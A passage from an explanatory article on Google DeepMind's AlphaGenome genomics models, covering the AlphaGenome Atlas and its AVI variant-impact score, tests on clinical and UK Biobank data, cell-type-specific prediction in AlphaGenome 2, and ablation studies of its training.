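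Some variants also act through other genes. Wang and colleagues give the example of *miR-96*, a gene for a microRNA, a short RNA that regulates the RNAs of many other genes. Mutations in the microRNA's key targeting sequence cause an inherited form of hearing loss. AlphaGenome only predicts changes within its 1 Mb window, so it cannot predict how a faulty regulator affects its targets elsewhere in the genome. Its training data and tests also focus on protein-coding genes, so microRNA genes are a weak point.

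*Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis* used AlphaGenome to score five fine-mapped variants linked to ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. One variant, assigned to the gene *ACTB*, scored in the top 1% for six kinds of measurement. The six are not independent, since at least two are different scores from the same RNA-seq predictions. *ACTB* encodes a structural protein that nearly all cells need, so a predicted change in its regulation does not by itself explain inflammation in the spine.

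Wang and colleagues recommend combining AlphaGenome's output with evidence about the relevant tissue, developmental stage, target gene and effect size. They also warn against using models for diagnosis and models for GWAS interchangeably, because a diagnosis usually requires one variant with a large effect, while GWAS variants often have modest effects.

### AlphaGenome Atlas

The AlphaGenome Atlas of September 2026 covers every possible single-letter change and more than 100 million insertions and deletions recorded in population databases, so researchers need to run the model only for variants not in the Atlas. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) gives the dataset's size as one petabyte (a million gigabytes). Researchers can search it on a website without writing code.

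Cheng, Taylor and colleagues describe the Atlas in a preprint, which the genomics blog Switzerland Omics (2026) examines in detail. Each variant has about 27,000 scores on average, or about 15,000 without the active-allele scores, which measure a signal's strength rather than its change. The Atlas also maps more than 2,500 recurring DNA motifs across the genome. In laboratory tests of three transcription factors, Cheng and colleagues found that the proteins bound at predicted motif sites, with some differences between cell types.

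Nobody can read 27,000 scores for every variant in a patient, so the Atlas also gives each variant a single number, the AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score. A separate model calculates it from 18 inputs:

- Ten summarise AlphaGenome's predictions, with one each for DNase-seq, ATAC-seq, transcription factor binding, histone marks, CAGE, PRO-cap, RNA-seq, polyadenylation, splicing and contact maps.
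- Four describe damage to proteins: the AlphaMissense score, and indicators for variants that cut a protein short, remove its start signal or remove its stop signal.
- Two measure evolutionary conservation.
- Two record whether the variant is an insertion or a deletion.

The AVI score therefore depends on more than AlphaGenome's predictions. A variant can have a high score because it damages a protein or changes strongly conserved DNA, even if AlphaGenome predicts little effect on regulation.

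### How the AVI score works

The developers trained the AVI model on labels based on how common each variant is, rather than on clinical diagnoses, because natural selection tends to keep a variant rare if it makes people less likely to have children. In gnomAD, a database of human variation, they labelled variants with a frequency below 0.1% "proxy impactful" and more common ones "proxy neutral". They used a cautious estimate of each variant's frequency in the ancestry group where it was most common.

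These labels are noisy. Many rare variants are harmless and are rare only because the mutation is recent. The labels can still be useful in bulk if harmful variants make up a larger share of the rare group than of the common group. Diseases that begin late in life leave a weaker signal in variant frequencies because they have less effect on how many children people have. Switzerland Omics also calls the 0.1% cutoff somewhat arbitrary, since selection acts on a continuous scale.

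Some DNA sequences mutate more often than others, which also affects how common variants are. The developers therefore balanced the two groups so that each had the same mix of single-letter changes in the same three-letter contexts. Without this step, the model could have improved its score by learning which sequences mutate often instead of which variants are harmful.

The raw score is a weighted sum:

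score = (w + w′) · x + b + b′ + d

Here x is the list of 16 inputs other than the insertion and deletion indicators, and d is an adjustment for insertions and deletions. The weights w and the constant b are the same for every variant. A small neural network computes the extra weights w′ and the extra constant b′ from each variant's inputs.

Suppose a variant has a splicing input of 2, a conservation input of 1, and zeros elsewhere. If the shared weights for these inputs are 0.3 and 0.4, and the network adds 0.6 and 0.1 to them, the score before the constants is 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 1, or 2.3, compared with 1.0 from the shared weights alone. The network can give splicing more weight when the splicing evidence is strong, and people can still inspect the score as a sum. The Atlas also reports how much each input contributed to a variant's score.

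The final raw score is the average from six such models. The software then converts its rank among all single-letter variants to a logarithmic scale:

AVI = −10 · log₁₀(share of variants that score at least as high)

An AVI score of 10 puts a variant in the top 10% of the 9 billion possible variants, a score of 20 in the top 1% (about 90 million variants), and a score of 30 in the top 0.1% (about 9 million). A score of 20 does not mean a 99% chance of disease.

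### Tests of the AVI score

One test asks whether AVI can separate pathogenic from benign variants in ClinVar, the clinical database that also supplied three of AlphaGenome's splicing benchmarks. Agentpedia's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) summarises the preprint's auPRC results:

| Variants | AVI | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| In introns | 0.76 | 0.44 (GPN-Star) |
| Synonymous | 0.57 | 0.35 (CADD) |
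| In the untranslated end of an RNA (3′ UTR) | 0.50 | 0.18 (GPN-Star) |
| In the untranslated start of an RNA (5′ UTR) | 0.26 | 0.27 (GPN-Star) |
| Protein-altering | 0.90 | 0.86 (GPN-Star) |

GPN-Star scores variants by comparing the genomes of many species, and CADD combines many kinds of annotation into one measure of harm. AVI's largest leads are outside protein-coding changes, which is where AlphaGenome's predictions should help most. But intronic and synonymous variants often cause disease by disrupting splicing, and neither model compared with AVI on those variants specializes in splicing. Pangolin, a specialized splicing model, came within 0.02 of AlphaGenome on similar variants in the original paper, so including a specialist might have narrowed AVI's lead.

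ClinVar is also an imperfect benchmark for AVI, because laboratories use population frequency and conservation to classify variants, and AVI was trained on the same kinds of information. Switzerland Omics points out that some circularity can remain even when none of the test variants were in the training data.

Experiments avoid this problem. In saturation genome editing, researchers make every possible single-letter change in part of a gene at its natural location and measure the effect on cells. In eight of ten such screens that the AVI model had not trained on, its predictions had the highest Spearman correlation with the measured effects.

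The AVI score also helped to explain one patient's epileptic encephalopathy, a severe brain disorder, by pointing to a variant in *DNM1*, a gene important for communication between neurons. Laura Covill, Anne O'Donnell-Luria and colleagues were using the score on unsolved cases of rare disease, Kahn (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion*. Splicing accounted for 69% of the variant's score. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant creates a splice site in a version of the gene's RNA found only in the brain, which would add 13 amino acids to the protein.

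Earlier RNA sequencing had been inconclusive because it used blood, where cells make very little of this part of the RNA. Laboratory experiments then confirmed the splicing change, and the variant was reclassified as likely pathogenic. Sequence-based predictions can help in cases like this one, where doctors cannot easily sample the affected tissue.

The researchers also tested 796 variants across 265 letters of *DNM1* in five cell lines and measured how often the cells used the splice site. AlphaGenome's splicing score identified the disruptive variants about as well as the specialised splicing programs did. Its auPRC was 0.943, while SpliceAI scored 0.940 and Pangolin 0.939. In the patient's case, AVI's advantage was ranking splicing variants in the same list as every other kind, so nobody had to suspect splicing first.

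A test on previously solved cases gives a better idea of how often AVI helps than the single success with *DNM1*. AVI placed the known causal variant among a patient's top 50 candidates in 29.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for CADD. A team that checked only those 50 would have missed the cause in about 70% of cases.

### Rare variants in UK Biobank

The Atlas can also help in studies of large populations. Gareth Hawkes, a geneticist at the University of Exeter, used it to look for rare non-coding variants that affect the blood levels of 2,028 proteins. His data came from up to 54,189 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study. He included only variants with a frequency below 0.1%, or at most about 108 copies in the whole group.

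Most variants this rare have too few carriers to test reliably one at a time, so geneticists test them in groups. A burden test, for instance, checks whether people who carry any of a group's variants have unusually high or low levels of a protein. Harmless variants in a group make an effect harder to detect, so Hawkes kept only the variants in the top 1% of AlphaGenome or AVI scores before testing each group.

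The region before the gene *PLA2G7* illustrates the effect:

| Rare variants in the group | Number | Test with the strongest result | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 526 | ACAT-O | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Selected with JARVIS, an older score | 33 | ACAT-O | 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Top 1% by AVI | 4 | Burden | 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ |

ACAT-O combines several tests and can detect a group in which only a few variants matter, but its result for all 526 variants was not significant after correction for the number of tests in the study. The four variants that AVI selected lowered the protein by an estimated 1.73 standard deviations. If only those four had an effect, and all 526 were equally common, the average effect across the group would be 1.73 × 4/526, or 0.013 standard deviations.

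Across all the proteins, filtering with the Atlas produced 22% more independent associations with groups of rare non-coding variants. After Hawkes and colleagues accounted for single variants already known to affect the proteins, 241 group associations remained, and 177 of them (73%) came from groups filtered with the Atlas. They also used the top 1% of non-coding variants to study body mass index and identified 19 regions for further research.

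These results are strong evidence that variants passing the filter are more likely to have real effects. They are weaker evidence that AlphaGenome predicts the mechanisms correctly, because an association does not show which molecular change caused it. Switzerland Omics notes that conservation and the frequency-based training may also account for part of AVI's success.

### Whether doctors can use the predictions

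Google DeepMind warns that AlphaGenome has not been validated or approved for any clinical purpose. According to Kahn, the Atlas preprint treats a prediction as only one part of the evidence for a diagnosis. It also acknowledges gaps in the training data and the model's limited ability to predict indirect effects through regulatory proteins.

Outside scientists mostly welcome the Atlas as a research tool. Jonathan Sebat, a psychiatric geneticist, said in Scientific American's *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases* that his laboratory can now look up scores instead of computing them. The same article describes the Atlas as far less accurate than Google DeepMind's database of protein structures. According to Agentpedia, Martin Kircher of the Max Delbrück Centre cautioned in *Nature* that the Atlas will not replace experiments or the assessment of individual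 cases.

Ben Lehner told The Independent that the Wellcome Sanger Institute had tested AlphaGenome against 500,000 new experiments and that it performed very well. But he considers most existing biological datasets too small and too poorly standardised for training such models. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that the predictions were not ready for clinics and that very rare variants remained difficult because good data are lacking.

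Žiga Avsec, who leads Google DeepMind's genomics work, told Kahn that AlphaGenome does well on some kinds of variants, including those that affect splicing or promoters, but can miss others, particularly in enhancers. A low score is therefore a poor reason to rule out an enhancer variant. This limitation will matter to more people as the European Bioinformatics Institute adds AVI to its Variant Effect Predictor, a widely used program for annotating variants, because many researchers may soon see the score without having looked for it.

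Switzerland Omics proposes a more demanding test than any in the preprint. Researchers would select variants of uncertain significance, which laboratories could not classify as harmful or harmless, and record AlphaGenome's predictions for them. They would then introduce each variant into suitable cells and compare the direction, size and cell type of the measured effect with the prediction.

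## Predicting differences between cell types

Enhancers usually work in particular cell types, so a variant in an enhancer may change a gene's RNA level in macrophages and have no effect in neurons. To predict this, a model must accurately predict how RNA levels differ between two cell types, which is harder than predicting the level they share.

Most of a genome track looks much the same in every cell type, because some genes are active everywhere and long stretches of DNA are silent everywhere. One example compares the RNA levels of four genes in T cells and in monocytes, another kind of white blood cell. The values are on a log₂ scale, so an increase of one unit means twice as much RNA.

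| Gene | T cells | Monocytes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | +1 |
| B | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| C | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Every gene differs twofold between the two cell types. A model that predicts the average for both (9.5, 7.5, 3.5 and 1.5) has a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with each column of measurements, although it predicts no differences between the cell types. A model that swaps the values for the two cell types, and so gets every difference backwards, still has a correlation of 0.96 with each column. Its error is obvious only from the correlation between the predicted and measured differences, which is −1.

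Training favours learning what cell types have in common, because most of the loss comes from differences between genes and between positions. A network can therefore reduce the loss substantially without distinguishing a T cell from a monocyte. AlphaGenome's RNA-seq loss partly counteracts this with a small extra term that compares each gene across tissues.

Variants make the problem harder because comparing a variant's effect in two cell types takes four predictions, one for each allele in each cell type. If a variant lowers a gene's log₂ expression by 1.0 in T cells and 0.2 in monocytes, a model that predicts a fall of 0.6 in both gets the direction and the average right but does not show that the variant acts mainly in T cells. In the reporter data of Bjerregaard and colleagues, AlphaGenome predicted a mutation's average effect in two cell lines better than the difference between them.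 Those lines come from a liver tumour and a leukaemia, and closely related cell types are presumably harder to tell apart.

### Results of the first model

To test cell-type specificity on withheld DNA, Avsec and colleagues first put the RNA-seq tracks on a common scale using quantile normalisation. This gives the tenth most active gene, for example, the same value in every track, so that differences in sequencing depth aren't mistaken for differences between cell types. They then computed correlations across genes within each track and across tracks for each gene.

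AlphaGenome outperformed Borzoi by 14.7% at predicting differences in gene expression between cell types, and Orca by 42.3% at predicting differences in contact maps. If both measures are correlations, which cannot exceed 1, Borzoi scored at most 0.87 and Orca at most 0.70. AlphaGenome's lead over Orca was only 6.3% on whole contact maps, probably because the structure that cell types share hid most of the gap between the two models.

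Avsec and colleagues write that AlphaGenome has some success predicting tracks for particular tissues and cell types, but that reproducing patterns across tissues remains difficult, as does predicting variant effects that depend on the type or state of the cell. They propose adding single-cell data, among other remedies.

### The limits of a fixed list of tracks

AlphaGenome's tracks come mostly from bulk tissue and cell lines, so researchers studying rarer cell types often have to choose a substitute, such as macrophages for microglia. Many readouts are missing even for cell types that have tracks.

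Using the same embeddings for all the tracks adds to the difficulty. Resting and activated T cells contain many of the same transcription factors, so their tracks may differ at a site only because one motif matters more after activation. The same 1,536 numbers per letter have to capture the motif's effect in both states and in hundreds of other samples. 文婷 (2026) similarly explains in *AI能从DNA锁定致病细胞了！谷歌AlphaGenome 2帮助糖尿病癌症寻找新药靶点* that predicting everything at once is efficient but makes it hard to separate similar cell types.

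Researchers can fine-tune the model on their own cells, but they then have to repeat the training for each new dataset.

### The cell type as an input

AlphaGenome 2 takes the DNA, the species and a condition as inputs. A condition is a tissue, cell line, cell type or cell state, such as an activated T cell. The model represents each condition as an embedding and uses that embedding throughout the network, starting in the earliest layers, to adjust the numbers that describe the DNA.

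Gayoso and colleagues make the adjustment with adaptive normalisation layers. In its usual form, such a layer computes

h′ = γ(c) · (h − μ)/σ + β(c)

where h is one of the numbers at a position, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation used to rescale it, and c is the condition embedding. The multiplier γ and the offset β depend on the condition.

For example, the transcription factor GATA1 is present in the precursors of red blood cells but not in most neurons. Suppose a filter detects GATA1's motif and has a rescaled value of 2 at some site. If the multiplier is 1.5 for red-cell precursors and 0.1 for neurons, and there is no offset, the value becomes 3 for the precursors and 0.2 for neurons. Every later layer, including the attention that links enhancers to promoters, then receives a strong motif signal for the precursors and almost none for neurons.

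Other groups had trained models on single-cell data or given them the cell type as an input. According to Gayoso and colleagues, neither step alone had substantially improved specificity over general models such as Borzoi and the original AlphaGenome. They attribute AlphaGenome 2's improvement to the combination of early conditioning and more training data.

Early conditioning makes the calculation depend on the cell type almost from the start, so the model has to process the DNA again for each one. Scoring one variant in 28 types of immune cell takes 56 runs, compared with two for the original model.

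### Single-cell data and DNA methylation

The new training data include 3,977 tracks of single-cell RNA-seq and ATAC-seq from 36 human and mouse studies. Researchers using these methods label the molecules from each cell with a barcode so that they can sort the reads by cell after sequencing. Each cell yields few reads. If a gene produces 0.05 reads per cell on average, most cells have none, but 2,000 cells of the same type have about 100 in total. Each track is therefore a pseudobulk, the sum of the reads from all the cells that researchers assigned to one type.

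A pseudobulk separates cell types that a tissue sample would mix, but its purity depends on how cells are assigned to types. If researchers label resting and activated cells simply as "T cells", the track averages the two. Many of the 36 studies measured RNA and accessibility together, which gives the network direct examples of how both vary between cell types.

AlphaGenome 2 also adds CpG methylation, a readout that Avsec and colleagues had said future models should include. A CpG is a C followed by a G, and cells can attach a methyl group to the C. The measured value is the share of DNA copies with the methyl group, so 30 methylated reads out of 40 give 0.75. Most CpGs in the human genome are methylated, but active promoters and many active enhancers have low methylation. The training data cover 185 human conditions.

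AlphaGenome 2 predicts methylation, but researchers can't give it a measured methylation pattern as an input. The original model missed methylation-related differences in DNA loops, and AlphaGenome 2 could therefore predict them only where a difference in sequence explains the methylation.

### Four stages of training

Gayoso and colleagues trained AlphaGenome 2 on the same two reference genomes as the original, in four stages:

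1. In pre-training, eight networks with different random starting weights learned to predict the tracks for a catalogue of reference conditions. Each condition groups all the readouts available for one tissue, cell line or cell type.
2. In condition refinement, the developers froze most of each network and continued to train only the condition embeddings and the layers that apply them.
3. In distillation, a single student learned to reproduce the eight networks' average predictions, as in the original model.
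4. In post-training, the developers froze the student and connected a cell encoder to it.

The second stage addresses the imbalance in the loss by holding the general rules of DNA fixed, so the model can reduce its errors only by describing each cell type better.

The cell encoder comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. The autoencoder was trained on 107 million RNA profiles, each from a single human cell. Post-training maps the compressed profile to a condition embedding that the frozen sequence model can use. A researcher with RNA data from a newly described cell state can then get predictions for that state without further training.

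Лищук (2026), in *Google DeepMind представила модель для предсказания эффектов вариантов генов AlphaGenome 2*, describes an example with cells from a study of a COVID-19 mRNA vaccine, which the model had not trained on. AlphaGenome 2 distinguished activated T cells from resting ones, which is unsurprising because it received the cells' RNA, and activation changes RNA. It also predicted that a variant linked to severe COVID-19 disrupts gene activity more strongly in the activated cells. This is a prediction about the effect of DNA, and testing it would require measuring the variant's effect in both states.

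### Filling in missing readouts

The original model has no output for a combination of assay and cell type that nobody measured. AlphaGenome 2 separates the condition from the output head, so one accessibility head can make predictions for many conditions, including those without accessibility data.

A rare cell type in the gut, for example, might have only RNA data. Those data are enough to produce a condition embedding, either during training or through the cell encoder. The network learns how embeddings relate to open chromatin from other cell types that have both RNA and accessibility data. The accessibility head can then use the rare cell type's embedding to predict an accessibility track that no laboratory has measured. Comparing the predictions for two alleles gives a variant's predicted effect on accessibility in that cell type.

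Such a prediction should be most reliable when the rare cell resembles well-studied ones. If the rare cell depends on a transcription factor that is inactive in every cell type with accessibility data, the network cannot have learned how that factor affects chromatin. A predicted track also adds no independent evidence to the RNA data, because the model derived it from those data. The best check is to withhold the results of a completed assay, predict them, and compare the prediction with the measurements.

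### Tests on immune cells

The main evidence on variants comes from TenK10K, a large study that maps eQTLs separately in 28 immune cell types. Gayoso and colleagues report that AlphaGenome 2 doubled the recall of causal eQTLs at 90% precision. Newzroom dot Africa's *DeepMind says new AlphaGenome 2 predicts how single-letter DNA changes matter* (2026) reports a recall of 30%, compared with 16% for the original AlphaGenome after fine-tuning on single-cell data.

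Precision is the share of flagged variants that are causal, and recall is the share of causal variants that the model flags. In a test with 1,000 causal variants, AlphaGenome 2 would flag 300 of them, along with about 33 non-causal ones. The fine-tuned original would flag 160 causal variants and about 18 non-causal ones.

A search of a whole region of the genome would produce more false positives than the benchmark because it would include more harmless variants. With ten times as many harmless variants, precision at the same cutoff would fall to 47%.

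The reported figures for predicting the direction of a variant's effect on a gene are 43% and 23%. These are probably the shares of eQTLs recovered at a fixed accuracy, as in the GTEx benchmark. They can't be the shares of directions that the models got right, since guessing would give 50%.

Fine-tuned AlphaGenome was also trained on single-cell data, so AlphaGenome 2's lead over it does not come simply from having such data. AlphaGenome 2 also outperformed specialised models trained on the target datasets, even when it inferred the condition from RNA and was not fine-tuned. This result is the best evidence that the cell encoder works on new cohorts. The comparison with the original AlphaGenome does not show how much early conditioning, the extra data and the new training stages each contributed.

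All these figures come from Google DeepMind and concern immune cells, which are easy to collect from blood. Gayoso and colleagues note that single-cell QTL studies cover few tissues. The model's accuracy on variants in neurons or the pancreas, for example, is much less certain, although these are among the tissues where researchers most need predictions.

Newzroom dot Africa also points out that Google DeepMind's documentation does not give the number of cell profiles that came from people of African ancestry. Ancestry matters less here than it would for a model trained on personal genomes, but it could still affect which cell states the profiles include.

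### Enhancers and inflammatory bowel disease

Gayoso and colleagues also report state-of-the-art results for matching enhancers to the genes they regulate. They published predicted enhancer–gene links for hundreds of human cell types, and scores for nearly 7 million variants that are common or associated with a trait. The main collection of CRISPRi experiments covers only K562 cells, so most of the predicted links are for cell types with few comparable experiments.

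A more concrete test used a variant linked to inflammatory bowel disease. The variant lies in a gene desert, a long stretch of DNA without genes, and experiments by James Lee's team had established that it makes the gene *ETS2* overactive in immune cells of the gut. Given seven candidate variants, AlphaGenome 2 identified the right one and predicted both the gene and the cell type, macrophages. According to 文婷, Lee told *Nature* that the calculation took 30 minutes, while his team's experiments had taken a year and a half.

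A random choice among seven variants would be right 14% of the time, but AlphaGenome 2 also identified the right gene and cell type, so luck is an unlikely explanation. As with *TAL1*, however, the developers knew the answer in advance. A prediction also could not have established that the effect is real, as Lee's experiments did. The case suggests that AlphaGenome 2 could help researchers decide faster which experiments to do first.

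### Scooby and MUSS

Other groups are building models that combine DNA sequence with single-cell data. Scooby predicts single-cell tracks from DNA, using a different decoder for each cell. *MUSS* (2026), from researchers at the Wellcome Sanger Institute, Cambridge and Stanford, describes a model that uses the original AlphaGenome as a component. For each cell, the model runs the DNA from measured regions of open chromatin through AlphaGenome's frozen network to get embeddings. It then uses distance-weighted attention to relate the open regions to one another and to genes, and predicts each gene's expression.

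MUSS predicts expression from measured accessibility, so its results are not directly comparable with those of a model that uses only DNA sequence. It also does not predict how a variant changes accessibility. The table gives Pearson correlations between predicted and measured expression for genes and cell types excluded from MUSS's training.

| Model | PBMC10K (blood) | BMMC (bone marrow) | Openproblem | Bone |
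|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borzoi | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Original AlphaGenome | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Scooby | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| MUSS | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The original AlphaGenome did better than Scooby on two datasets and worse on the other two, so designing a model for single cells does not necessarily make it more accurate. AlphaGenome's predictions were often wrong in scale. R² penalises errors of scale as well as pattern, and on the bone marrow data AlphaGenome's R² was −0.05, slightly worse than predicting the same average for every gene, while MUSS's was 0.48.

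MUSS may have a hidden advantage on the withheld genes. The published AlphaGenome student model was trained on the whole reference genome, so if the researchers used that version, the embeddings came from a model that had already been trained on those genes' DNA.

These correlations are for the whole expression profile of a cell type, so a model can score highly by predicting the pattern that cell types share, as in the four-gene example. For genes that were in the training data, a simple linear method reached 0.90 on the blood dataset and 0.97 on the bone marrow dataset, close to MUSS's 0.91 and 0.98. High scores of this kind are therefore weak evidence that any of the models can tell related cell types apart.

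A clustering test addresses that question more directly. The MUSS researchers grouped blood cells by each model's embeddings and compared the groups with the known cell types. They used a score that is about 0 for random groups and 1 for a perfect match. AlphaGenome's embeddings scored 0.10 and MUSS's scored 0.54. AlphaGenome's embeddings describe DNA without information about any particular cell, so the low score fits the view that a model needs this information before its final layer. The researchers did not test AlphaGenome 2, which has this information from its earliest layers.

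## Why one model predicts all the readouts

Predicting thousands of tracks from the same embeddings makes similar cell types hard to separate, so the design needs a compensating benefit. The usual case for it combines three claims. The first is that researchers need several readouts to see how a variant acts, because it can act at any of several steps between DNA and finished RNA. The second is that training on all the readouts makes each prediction more accurate. The third is that one model works better than a set of specialised models used together. Some of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a researcher might accept the first and still prefer to get the readouts from several programs.

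### Different ways to lose RNA

Suppose three variants lower a gene's measured RNA. One breaks a transcription factor's motif in an enhancer 20 kb from the gene. Another breaks a splice donor, and cells destroy many of the abnormal RNAs that result. The last creates a polyadenylation signal early in the final exon, so many RNAs end too soon. The expression score could be the same for all three, but the other readouts should differ:

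| Readout | Broken enhancer motif | Broken splice donor | New polyadenylation signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor binding, accessibility and H3K27ac at the variant | Fall | Little change | Little change |
| PRO-cap at the start of the gene | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Splice sites and junctions | Little change | Donor lost, junctions change | Little change |
| RNA-seq coverage | Falls over all the exons | Changes most around the affected exon | Falls after the new end site |

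PRO-cap helps because it detects RNAs that the polymerase is still making, before cells can destroy them. The *APOL4* variant is an eQTL that seems to act by breaking a splice donor. The leukaemia insertion near *TAL1* creates an enhancer, so the predicted chromatin marks and RNA rise together.

Some of these differences are visible only in the predicted tracks. The standard PRO-cap score covers 501 bp around the variant, so if the variant is in an enhancer 20 kb from the gene's start, a researcher has to inspect the track at the gene's start. For polyadenylation, the main evidence is the shape of the RNA coverage near the gene's end.

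The expression score can fall even when the cell makes as many RNAs as before, because the score averages coverage over all the gene's exons. Suppose the exons total 2,000 letters, with a coverage of 10 throughout. If a variant makes half of the RNAs end 500 letters early, coverage over those letters falls to 5. The average becomes (1,500 × 10 + 500 × 5)/2,000, or 8.75, and the score is ln(8.75/10), or −0.13. Exon skipping lowers the average in the same way.

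How a variant acts also affects what a researcher should do next. For a suspected splicing variant, the obvious experiment is to sequence the gene's RNA and look for the abnormal junction; for an enhancer variant, it is to measure chromatin accessibility in the right cell type. Possible treatments also differ, because antisense oligonucleotides, short synthetic strands that bind to RNA, can sometimes correct splicing but can't repair a broken motif in an enhancer. Avsec and colleagues suggest using AlphaGenome to help design these oligonucleotides.

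### Combining scores from several readouts

The additional readouts help AlphaGenome separate causal eQTLs from matched controls. With the expression score alone, its auROC was 0.68. Avsec and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, on the sizes of each variant's scores for all the readouts. They trained it on some chromosomes and tested it on others. The auROC rose to 0.75, compared with 0.71 for a random forest trained on Borzoi's scores.

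Part of this gain may come from training on known eQTLs, since the plain expression score had no such training. To control for this, Avsec and colleagues also trained a random forest on RNA-seq scores alone. It did worse than the one trained on all the readouts, so the additional readouts contribute to the gain.

AlphaGenome's accessibility scores may help a classifier partly because they shrink much less than its expression scores as a variant gets farther from the gene. A variant that closes an enhancer 60 kb away might therefore have an unremarkable expression score but a clear accessibility score, and a classifier that receives both can still detect it.

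The benefit of using several readouts depends on the question and on how the scores are combined. In the CAGI5 reporter assay, adding predicted RNA and histone marks to accessibility hardly helped. For variants linked to traits, the developers tried the average effect over tracks, the largest effect, and a measure in between. AlphaGenome did best with the largest effect, as one would expect if a typical variant clearly affects only a few tracks.

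These results support examining many readouts, but they do not show that one network has to produce them all. A random forest could just as well take its inputs from separate accessibility, splicing and expression models.

### Why joint training might help

The statistical argument for joint training is that other tracks can make up for the small number of examples in RNA-seq data. An RNA-seq track for one tissue has only about 20,000 examples of gene expression, one per protein-coding gene. Accessibility and histone tracks show which of more than 400,000 enhancers are active. A network that learns a motif from its effects on accessibility can use what it learned to predict RNA.

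Additional tracks also help average out noise. If k tracks measure the same thing with independent errors of equal size, the error of their average is smaller by a factor of √k, so four tracks halve it. Real tracks share some of their errors and measure partly different things, so the gain is smaller.

Nagai and colleagues explain that joint training can also do harm, because features useful for many tracks can crowd out those that distinguish closely related cell types.

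### Training with fewer readouts

Avsec and colleagues tested joint training with ablations, experiments that remove part of a design and train the model again. They divided the readouts into four groups: accessibility together with contact maps, expression together with transcription initiation, splicing, and histone marks. In each run, only one group was used to train the layers that all the heads share. For the other groups, training changed only the weights of their own heads. In a histone-only run, for example, the RNA-seq head made its predictions from embeddings that the network had learned from histone marks.

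This arrangement let the developers test every network on every task, using six measures for tracks and six for variants. They trained eight networks per group, each from different random starting weights, and compared them with the average of four networks trained on everything. They also ran one set of experiments that left out one group at a time, and another that started with one group and added the others.

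| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Training on one group | Usually worse than training on everything, and often harmful to variant predictions |
| Leaving out one group | Usually only modest losses |
| Adding groups one by one | Tracks improve most when their own kind of data is added; variant predictions gain most from the early addition of expression and accessibility data |

Networks trained only on the accessibility group predicted accessibility variants well, so the other readouts added little to those predictions. A variant usually changes accessibility at its own position, and the accessibility tracks already show which motifs matter. Training on the full set of readouts improved eQTL predictions. An eQTL can act through an enhancer, a promoter, splicing or the end of the RNA, and no single group covers all of these equally well.

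Avsec and colleagues suggest that the readouts are partly redundant, which would explain why training on only one group often worsens predictions while leaving out one group hardly matters. Splicing motifs are a plausible example. RNA-seq coverage drops sharply at the edges of exons, so a network can learn these motifs from RNA-seq even without splicing data. Training on accessibility alone does little to teach a network about them.

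Redundancy also makes it harder to interpret the results of adding groups one by one. Suppose the network can learn the same enhancer motifs from either accessibility or histone marks, and learning them raises a score by 0.05. Whichever group is added first gets credit for the whole 0.05, and the other appears useless. The small gains from later additions therefore don't prove that those readouts are uninformative.

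The four groups in the main experiment leave out transcription factor binding, although it has more human tracks than any other readout. The experiment also varied the kinds of assay rather than the number of samples. Even the accessibility-only networks learned from 472 human accessibility tracks, so they are not equivalent to a specialist such as ChromBPNet, which trains on one experiment at a time.

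The ablations support joint training, which helps most with variants that can act in several ways and only a little with accessibility variants. If the readouts are as redundant as the modest losses suggest, adding more kinds of assay may help less than adding new cell types, which were a large part of the new training data for AlphaGenome 2.

### Resolution, input length and distillation

Google DeepMind says AlphaGenome could cover so many readouts because it combines single-letter resolution with a long input. Avsec and colleagues tested the effects of resolution and input length separately.

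To test the effect of resolution, the researchers trained networks to predict accessibility, expression and splicing in bins of 1, 2, 8, 32 or 128 DNA letters, leaving the main body of the network unchanged. Single-letter training gave the best results. Accuracy declined with larger bins for ATAC-seq tracks and for PSI5 and PSI3, the proportions that describe how cells pair splice sites. Contact maps and histone marks, which already use large bins, were hardly affected.

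Predictions of variant effects also changed little with resolution, because many variant scores combine values over a wide region. An accessibility score adds up the signal over 501 letters, or about four 128-letter bins, and an expression score averages over whole exons. Single-letter resolution therefore helps mainly with the exact shape of tracks and with splicing. A coarser model would probably work almost as well for someone interested only in variants that affect expression.

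The researchers compared input windows of 8, 32, 131 and 512 kb with the full megabase. Each training step covered the same total amount of DNA, so a network with 8 kb windows processed about 8,000 of them at a time, compared with 64 megabase windows. Shortening the windows therefore reduced only the context around each position.

Training and testing with the full megabase (1 Mb) gave the best overall results. A network trained on 1 Mb became steadily less accurate as the test windows got shorter. Networks trained on 32 kb or less did worse than those trained on longer sequences, even when tested on the full megabase, because a network has to learn how to use distant DNA during training.

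When given shorter sequences, the network trained on 1 Mb inputs often performed as well as networks trained on those lengths. Researchers can therefore use the same model with a shorter input when speed matters more than including distant enhancers.

The last ablation tested distillation, which trains a student model on the predictions of teacher models. Students trained on 64 teachers performed about as well as the averaged predictions of four separate networks, and sometimes better, while using a quarter of the computation per prediction.

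Even a student with a single teacher did better on some tasks, including accessibility QTLs, splicing outliers and the direction of eQTL effects. Averaging can't explain this, because the student had only one set of predictions to copy. The random mutations in its training sequences are a more likely reason. Nagai and colleagues point out that a network trained for accuracy can respond erratically to small changes in sequence. Training on mutated DNA may make the student respond more smoothly.

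Results without the mutations are consistent with this explanation:

| Task | Change in score without random mutations |
|---|---|
| Direction of eQTL effects | −0.06 |
| Splicing outliers | −0.015 |
| Identifying causal eQTLs | −0.01 |
| Identifying causal splicing QTLs | −0.01 |

The loss is by far the largest for the direction of eQTL effects, where AlphaGenome's advantage over Borzoi is also most useful. Distillation with mutated DNA may therefore explain much of that advantage, separately from joint training.

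### Two smaller models against one

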